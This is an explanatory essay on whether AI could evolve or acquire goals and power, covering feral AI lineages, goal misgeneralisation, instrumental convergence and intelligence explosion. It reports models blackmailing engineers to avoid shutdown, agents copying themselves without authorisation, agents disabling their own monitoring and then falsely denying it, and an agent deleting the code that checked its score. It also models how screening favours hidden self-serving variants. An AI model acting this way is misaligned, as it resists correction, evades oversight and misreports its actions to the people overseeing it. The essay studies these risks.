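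Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published its parameters. The April paper argues that with so many people making changes, the process resembles ecology more than farming. Even if a developer selects for docility, platforms that use its model may select for holding users' attention or evading filters, and adversaries may select for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that domestication has nearly always worked without central control. Thousands of medieval farmers bred their own crops, and dog breeders selected for many different traits. In his view, people who breed a harmful AI system are still breeders, and the harm comes from their intentions.

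Having many breeders with different aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will become self-serving, but more likely that somebody will produce a system that spreads by itself. Even if each breeder has only a small chance of producing one, the combined chance can be large, as in Sagan's argument about intelligent species. One such system could start an ecosystem scenario.

Some projects already fall between the two scenarios. On the platform Spore.fun, AI agents issue cryptocurrency tokens to support themselves, and the rules require unsuccessful agents to delete themselves. Nobody directly controls a running agent, but people buy and sell the tokens, so human choices still affect which agents survive.

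Breeders also have to judge AI systems by their behaviour, because nobody understands their inner workings well enough to inspect them directly. Müller and colleagues argue that such testing can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one task in a million. Testers who check 10,000 tasks have a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then run a million copies, each doing a hundred tasks a day, the dangerous behaviour will occur about a hundred times a day.

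Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders chose dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. This is a good reply to the claim that selection is blind whenever the breeder can't see inside, but a weaker one to the claim that testing misses rare failures. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accidentally reactivating a dormant gene. A flaw in a widely copied model could also appear in every copy at once.

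The April paper argues that AI models already deceive people and that some hidden behaviours survive safety training, which makes it hard to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks the deception mostly comes from the large amount of human writing the models were trained on, which leads them to produce deceptive text in situations where a character in a story would deceive. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to leave more copies than honest ones over many generations. Boudry thinks the opposite happens, because companies retrain models they catch deceiving people.

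Müller and colleagues answer that the origin of the deception doesn't matter. A system that learned during training to deceive could still use deception to influence people, gain new abilities and eventually reproduce with heritable changes. This is a plausible route from a breeder scenario to an ecosystem scenario, though each step still needs evidence. Boudry is probably right that natural selection didn't produce the deception seen so far, but companies can only retrain a model to remove deception they notice.

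The two sides disagree most about how soon an ecosystem scenario could begin. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues ask whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where the COVID-19 pandemic began. Boudry objects that the virus came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that they were comparing the warnings. They say people knew how new diseases could jump from animals to humans and could have reduced the risk with stricter rules. Boudry doubts that anyone had foreseen every route, since many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza.

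Müller and colleagues also cite reports that language models have copied themselves without explicit instructions, in some cases without authorisation. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. An ecosystem scenario would also require copies that differ in heritable ways, stay running for many generations and obtain computing power without their owners' cooperation. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing and how much damage those systems could do.

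### When control is imperfect

The April paper warns that any imperfect control over AI reproduction will select most strongly for ways to escape that control. In the earlier example, a self-serving variant leaves 5 percent more copies per generation than ordinary systems, so people can cancel this advantage by removing about 4.8 percent of its copies each generation.

Now suppose the variant has two forms, one obvious and one hidden. In each generation, people catch 10 percent of the obvious copies but only 1 percent of the hidden ones. The obvious form shrinks by 5.5 percent a generation (1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945), while the hidden form grows by about 4 percent (1.05 × 0.99 ≈ 1.04). The table starts with 99 obvious systems and one hidden system among 9,900 ordinary systems. The number of ordinary systems stays constant.

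| Generation | Obvious form | Hidden form | Total self-serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 25 | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| 50 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 75 | 1 | 18 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| 125 | 0 | 127 | 127 |

During the first 50 generations of screening, the number of self-serving systems falls by 87 percent, and the number that people catch falls from about ten per generation to fewer than one. The total number of self-serving systems then rises, passing its starting level at about generation 119. At generation 100, 48 are still running, but anyone who judged the problem by the number caught would think it was nearly solved.

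The screening still helped, since without it both forms would have grown by 5 percent a generation. The result also depends on the assumption that hiding does not slow a system's growth. If hiding reduced growth by four percentage points, catching 1 percent of the hidden form would be enough to stop it from spreading. People who want to control self-serving systems can therefore try to make hiding slow the systems' growth, as well as to catch more of them.

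Antibiotics have a similar effect on bacteria. They kill the susceptible ones and leave the resistant ones to multiply, and bacteria can also pick up resistance genes from other lineages. Many resistant strains grow more slowly when no antibiotic is present. Antibiotics have saved a great many lives, but doctors continually need new ones.

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest comparison to feral AI. A new virus may have an advantage at first, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but security companies update their software long before every computer is infected. This contest has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. Boudry expects a similar contest with feral AI, with people using obedient AI systems to hunt feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

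The history of computer viruses is weaker evidence than it appears, because most viruses don't evolve. Human programmers design the improvements, so the record shows only that defenders can keep up with other humans. They might not keep up with a program that improves itself. Boudry also mentions an exception to the pattern in nature, when early humans drove many large and far less intelligent animals to extinction. Boudry responds that feral AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones as well as with people. That protects people only if the domesticated systems are capable enough to win and remain loyal.

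### Measuring evolvability

The difference between breeder and ecosystem scenarios doesn't much help a regulator who can't tell which one a system belongs to. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that safety assessments cover both how capable a system is and whether it could become a lineage. They list five properties to check, which can be applied to the two experiments as follows.

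| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies by itself | Yes | Only when the control program picks it |
| Passes on changes | Yes, in its code | Yes, in its code |
| Source of variation | Random errors | The agents' own edits |
| Selection pressure | Competition for memory and processor time | Scores on tests that humans chose |
| Access to the outside world | None | Limited network access from a sealed environment |

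Rana and Singh want assessors to examine the whole system around a model, because an agent can change without any change to the model's parameters. They cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own instructions, skills and memory while it works. Those revisions can accumulate if the agent's successors inherit them.

Under one proposal, developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of descent, much as breeders keep pedigrees. The records would cover instructions, memories, tools and any merged models. Developers could release an agent only if it could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, each variant had a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and it passed shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

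These conditions would work best on developers who comply with them. A criminal who modifies an open-weight model would keep no pedigree, and a stolen copy might keep running after its signature is revoked. The proposal also gives no numerical limits. One useful measure would be the average number of surviving copies that each unauthorised copy produces, similar to the reproduction number for a disease. A lineage tends to die out if this number stays below one, even if people never catch every copy, and tends to grow if it stays above one.

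## Whether machine learning produces systems with goals of their own

Training a neural network, like natural selection, could produce drives that nobody designed. Engineers choose the score that training raises, but they don't choose the calculations the network uses to earn it, and many different networks can earn the same score. One network might pursue what the engineers wanted. Another might pursue something that coincided with it in the training examples, and a third might pursue nothing and rely on a large stock of habits. Training can't separate them while their scores are equal. The differences appear later, in situations that training didn't cover.

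### Designed for a purpose, or pursuing one

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the best-known account of this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what people optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. People design bottle caps to keep water in, for example, but a bottle cap doesn't optimise for anything. An optimiser, in their sense, searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

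Training is an optimiser, since it searches through settings of a network's parameters. If the resulting network also searches through plans, it is a second optimiser, with an objective the engineers did not write. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser.

Hubinger and colleagues use the human brain as their main illustration. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly care about other things, and someone who decides not to have children does badly by evolution's standard. They offer this only as an analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. It shows that selecting only on results can produce something with aims of its own, but not how often that happens.

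They also imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may go skilfully to the furniture. Worse, a system might come to understand the training objective and earn high scores only as a means to a different goal, which it pursues openly once training is over.

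This was mostly conjecture in 2019, when Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training finds such optimisers were very poorly understood. They define an optimiser by its internal structure, so behaviour alone can't prove that a network is one. The predictive test of agency is easier to pass, because a network that ran only on habits would pass it if those habits together amounted to steady pursuit of a goal.

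### The agent that ran past its coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a real case much like the red doors. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

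The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They define it by comparing the hypothesis that an agent chooses its actions to maximise some reward with the hypothesis that it is a mechanism that isn't optimising anything. If the first hypothesis makes the observed behaviour more probable, but the agent earns little of the intended reward, it is pursuing some other goal. This definition is close to a mathematical version of Dennett's test of agency.

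The agent's success rate is weak evidence of its goal, because any agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 percent, and the small difference could come from learning to avoid lava and monsters. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found signs that the internal state of such an agent doesn't represent the coin at all, in which case the coin could not have been its goal.

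A little variety in training makes a large difference to what an agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them wherever they were in the level.

In another of the experiments, an agent learned to treat a means as an end. It needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless.

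These agents had goals that nobody gave them, but very little volition. Their goals applied only within one game.

### Instrumental convergence

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to seek means that are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom developed this idea, known as instrumental convergence, in 2012. He argued that most goals give an agent reason to preserve itself, gain resources, keep its present goals, improve its own thinking and develop better technology.

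*Instrumental Convergence*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares means that are useful for many different goals to fuel. Almost all drivers need to stop for petrol, wherever they are going. On this view, a machine would avoid being switched off even if it didn't care about its own existence, because it can't finish its work once it is off.

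Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal. If both are true, a very intelligent machine needn't care about people but would have reasons to want the things they depend on. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that turned the whole planet into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

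Two philosophers have argued that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because the attempt would demand too much of them and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says he would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He distinguishes three increasingly strong claims: that power would help an agent achieve most goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Predictions of catastrophe depend on the third claim, but most arguments for instrumental convergence support only the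 first.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) tries to give the thesis a mathematical basis. It describes an environment as a set of states with possible moves between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns as much reward as possible.

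A hypothetical robot can end up in one of three states: switched off, working in the kitchen or working in the garden. When its owner tries to switch it off, the robot can either allow this and stay off for good, or prevent it and then choose between the kitchen and the garden. The robot acts to maximize its long-run average reward, and the three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one of six possible orders.

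| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Allow shutdown |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Allow shutdown |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Prevent it, go to the kitchen |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Prevent it, go to the kitchen |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Prevent it, go to the garden |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Prevent it, go to the garden |

Preventing shutdown is best in four of the six cases only because staying on leads to two possible states, while shutdown leads to one. The example does not assume that the robot fears being switched off. With 99 places to work, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred.

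Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the reward an agent could expect, averaged over the goals it might have. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in one state can expect 1/2. A robot that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

The general theorem doesn't require random rewards. It considers every way of reassigning a given reward function's rewards among the states, and it applies to any reward function. It compares two actions whose long-run outcomes don't overlap, where the first action's outcomes include a relabelled copy of the second's. In the example, the kitchen on its own is a relabelled copy of "off". At least as many of the reassigned reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. Many environments have this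 kind of symmetry. In Pac-Man, a player who dies has one outcome left and a player who survives has thousands, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

The theorem applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. It doesn't model training or other agents, so power in this sense needn't come at anyone's expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when such power-seeking disempowers anyone. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so counting all possible reward functions doesn't predict how real systems will behave.

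### What survives the criticism

Thorstad challenges the use of state counts to predict what a robot will do. Suppose engineers replace the robot's off state with Dreamland, a set of harmless states that the robot can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has three states, a Dreamland state is best in three cases out of five, so by the same reasoning most robots would go there voluntarily, and the danger would be easy to remove. If a clever robot would see that counting sheep is much the same as being off, then the number of states doesn't predict what it will do, and the argument that it would resist shutdown fails too.

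A defender could answer that a running machine can affect the world in ways that matter to many goals, while imaginary sheep matter to hardly any. That seems right, but it is a claim about which goals are likely, and the theorem was supposed to work without any such claim.

Thorstad also doubts that reassigned rewards tell us much about a particular agent. Someone who helps an old woman across the street doesn't do so by luck, even though most rearrangements of their values would have them rob or blackmail her. They didn't get their values at random from their upbringing, and agents don't get their goals at random from training. The CoinRun agent supports this point, but it also shows that a goal can be far from random and still be wrong. It learned to go right because that rule was easy to learn and always led to the reward in training. So it matters whether survival and resources also tend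 to accompany reward in training. The agent that hoarded keys suggests that things useful for reaching a goal sometimes do.

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, called Sia, has desires drawn at random. In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one is seizing all the world's resources. Gallow finds three biases, which appear only when there are more than two acts or when one choice leads to another: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that allow more choices later, and towards keeping one's present desires.

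Whether Sia would keep its desires can be worked out in the same way as the robot example. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. There are three possible outcomes: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. Changing them is better only if the third outcome is the best of the three. If how much Sia likes each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

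A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent, Sia, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if Sia survives. If Sia's desires are random, Sia will probably play Russian roulette, because most of the possible plans begin with it. A bias towards an act also doesn't make the act likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

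*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may well be correct, but an agent that compares outcomes before changing its goals will still tend to keep them in cases like Sia's.

Other desires may also limit the desire for power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without destroying every competitor, since it may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

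The argument supports only the fairly modest claim that an agent that has goals and plans ahead will often have some reason to keep its options open and its goals unchanged. Whether it acts on that reason depends on what else it wants, and Gallow concludes that only empirical work can establish what, if anything, AI systems will want.

### Whether programs have goals at all

Boudry thinks the debate confuses two meanings of "goal". Animals have drives that are present in every situation and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to survive. A program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self, and a language model does nothing unless someone prompts it.

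Boudry thinks deception likewise requires something that stands to gain from it. A moth with deceptive wing markings does not know what it is doing, but the genes for the markings spread because the markings fool predators. A deployed language model's future does not depend on whether it fools its user, so in Boudry's view it can produce only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that declares its love produces only the appearance of romance.

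The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in 2019, arguing that people project onto machines a survival instinct that humans got from evolution. Turner and colleagues presented their theorem partly as a reply to this charge of anthropomorphism. The engineer Eric Drexler repeated the charge in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025). He argues that all of an animal's abilities rest on self-preservation because each of its ancestors had to survive long enough to reproduce, whereas training does not require a network to preserve itself. He adds that many AI products are loose collections of models that start up for one task and then shut down, so there is no lasting entity to have a goal.

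Séb Krier, who works at Google, denies that superintelligence has to come as "a unitary entity with drives of its own", but not that it is possible. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Krier had criticised, responded in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that people inside AI companies routinely talk about their models' motives because it is useful and predicts what the models do. The group also expects many AIs with many different goals. Boudry thinks this misses Krier's point, which was about whether any single AI has goals coherent enough to make it one agent.

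Volition, as defined at the start, requires neither a sense of self nor a stake in survival, so the biological meaning of "goal" is stricter than the question needs. A machine that steadily imitated a power-hungry character would be about as dangerous as one that was power-hungry. A chatbot's inactivity between prompts also matters little, because ordinary software can keep prompting a model for days. The objection about coherence is more serious. If a model's apparent goals change with every prompt, attributing goals to it may work well for predicting its behaviour within one conversation but not at all beyond it. In that case its goals don't persist, and it has no more volition than a car's navigation program.

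### How models behaved in 2025 and 2026

An agent with a persistent goal should pursue it across otherwise unrelated tasks, and under different names and in different stories, whereas an agent that only takes its task too literally should stop when the task ends or changes. Most tests detect misbehaviour within a single task, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

What a model says it would do is weak evidence of how it will act. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can give good answers in conversation and still behave badly when given tools and a task.

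In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, a model told to serve American interests learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they had to prevent being decommissioned because they could no longer serve American interests afterward. This reasoning matches Bostrom's description of instrumental convergence almost exactly. But the goal came from the model's instructions, so the result is evidence that a model can pursue an assigned task without restraint, not that it already had a goal of its own.

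In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's own models behaved this way. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, and concluded that the main problem was a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. In an unfamiliar situation, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs typically do in such stories, probably because of the science fiction in its training data.

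Two findings support Boudry's view that the models were imitating text. In a test involving sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it also misbehaved fairly often as Claude. A survival drive that was present in every situation should not depend so much on a name. The second finding is that extra training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail, reduced the misbehaviour.

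Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of correcting Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model chose the unethical option, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
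| More examples with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on advice was the most informative case, because it improved the AI's behaviour in tests where the AI had to act, even though in the training conversations a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated audit, whereas training on close copies of the tests hardly improved behaviour outside them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

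Training on close copies seems to have taught the model something like the CoinRun agent's rule, which fitted little beyond the training cases. Training on advice changed the model's behavior in situations that had little in common with the training, which is much better evidence of a persistent disposition, in this case one that Anthropic wanted. A model that refuses to blackmail Kyle, although blackmail would serve the goal in its instructions, is acting on something it brought to the task, so it comes closer to volition than the model that blackmails him. Developers may therefore deliberately produce systems with lasting goals while trying to make them safe.

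It is unclear how stable such dispositions are. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was not a hard test. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what it believed than when asked what Claude believed. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't test. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

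Misbehaviour has also occurred outside fictional tests. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own agents. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

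Excessive persistence could explain the weakened monitoring, since an agent that keeps trying to finish a job may remove whatever is in its way. It explains the false denial less well, though a model might also misreport its actions by mistake, or because people in its training text often deny what they have done. The evidence for a persistent goal would be stronger if an agent repeatedly weakened monitoring across unrelated jobs, including jobs that the monitoring did not hinder, and continued after its instructions changed.

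## Whether superior ability would become power over humanity

An AI system with lasting goals of its own would still need the means to achieve them when people objected, and being cleverer than those people might not be enough. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues from the project that built the atomic bomb petitioned President Truman not to use it on Japan without first publishing detailed surrender terms. Truman probably never saw the petition, and the United States bombed Hiroshima within three weeks. The scientists understood the weapon far better than the people who decided to use it, but the army controlled it. Szilard's intelligence gave him power mainly when the government wanted what he offered, as in 1939, when he drafted the letter from Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt that helped to start American work on the bomb.

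Those who expect AI to be in a stronger position than Szilard was argue that its abilities might grow quickly, that many copies could work together, and that it might come to control armies, money and infrastructure.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for the process in which machines design ever better machines. His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. Each new machine would be better at research than the last, but the remaining improvements would be harder to make, because earlier machines would already have made the easy ones.

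In a simple model of how the two effects interact, AI systems do all the research, the first doubling of their ability takes 12 months, and systems with twice the ability do research twice as fast. If each doubling needs *d* times as much research as the one before, it takes *d*/2 times as long.

| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Time for all ten |
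|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 3.8 months | 0.9 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3 times | 12 months | 61 months | 461 months | 113 years |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than four years, however many doublings occur. No real system can double forever, so something outside the model, such as the supply of electricity, would eventually stop the growth. This could happen before the machines became much more capable than people, or long after.

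The result depends on the assumption that doubling the systems' ability doubles the speed of research. AI research requires experiments, which need chips. If doubling the systems' ability made research only 40 percent faster because they had to wait for chips, each doubling in the first row would take about 7 percent longer than the last (1.5/1.4 ≈ 1.07), so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

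In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad gives several reasons to expect improvement in AI to slow down. Good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and chips and energy have physical limits. Large increases in computing power also tend to bring only modest gains in ability. In chess and Go, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly steady gains in playing strength. Thorstad adds that the prediction of an intelligence explosion is so dramatic that it needs much better evidence than its defenders have given.

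In a well-known example of ideas getting harder to find, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density had doubled about 21 times in between, so each doubling needed only about 15 percent more research than the last. That is far below the factor of two at which growth in the model stops accelerating. If AI research is similar, an explosion could still happen as long as each doubling of ability made research at least 15 percent faster. Thorstad's points about slow steps and poor returns to computing power are therefore more damaging than the point about ideas.

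### AI systems doing AI research

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. In one regular test, a model receives code that trains a small AI and tries to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

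Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

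More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, for example, even instant coding could at most double their progress, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

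Staff surveys are not much more reliable. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their findings. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's estimate fell to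 1.4 times the earlier rate when it included models from all developers.

Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis matters because, in the simple model, a moderate bottleneck is enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown.

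An explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research again. If AI doubled the speed of research only once, each later doubling of ability would take half as long as it otherwise would, but the doublings would not keep getting shorter.

The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration.

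### How soon and how far

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in AI's abilities. This makes an explosion more plausible, because a company can adopt a better algorithm without waiting for new chip factories. But his paper *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips could still slow the search for algorithms.

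Kaplan gives no date for an explosion but says people must avoid recursive self-improvement in which AI systems build their own successors without human oversight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies set limits on how far they reduce their models' loss in the first stage of training, and pass each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan sees both advantages and drawbacks in using this loss as the measure. The loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

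The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at. Researchers can measure whether an idea works, and much of their progress comes from persistence and combining known ideas rather than from new theory.

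Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's essay, objected that defining a measure that models can't game is most of the work. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, earned a perfect score by deleting the code that checked it. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers already have hard measures of general ability, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. A study that Patel supported found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 in the first stage of training than better network designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Neither task requires expertise outside machine learning, so an AI that was good only at machine learning could do both.

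Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software alone can drive an intelligence explosion. In an interview published on 27 November (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he described such an explosion as a feedback loop in which AI systems use a fixed stock of chips ever more efficiently, producing perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent. They agreed that even the lower figure is high enough to require a serious plan.

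The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large computing systems within a few years. But in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that this will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". METR's findings so far are consistent with this, since a company can improve its models twice as fast without changing what kind of thing they are.

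### Many copies

An AI system could gain power even if its ability stopped growing, because the chips used to train a model can also run a great many copies of it at once. Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a company would need chips that together did about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second.

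Running a neural network takes about two operations per active parameter for each token it produces. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so the table uses two possible sizes, with each copy assumed to produce 100 tokens (about 75 words) per second.

| Active parameters | Copies, if chips are as efficient as in training | Copies, if chips are a tenth as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 580,000 | 58,000 |
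| 1 trillion | 58,000 | 5,800 |

Chips usually run a model less efficiently than they train it, because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Even the lowest figure amounts to a workforce of thousands that can start the same day, run around the clock and write about thirty times as fast as people speak.

Such a workforce would avoid some problems of human organisations. Its members would all begin with the same knowledge, and none would leave to join a rival. If the model had a lasting goal, the copies would probably share it. But if their goals came mainly from their instructions, as in the blackmail tests, copies working for different customers could oppose each other. A thousand identical copies checking a plan might all miss the same flaw. Extra copies also don't help with a task whose steps have to happen one after another.

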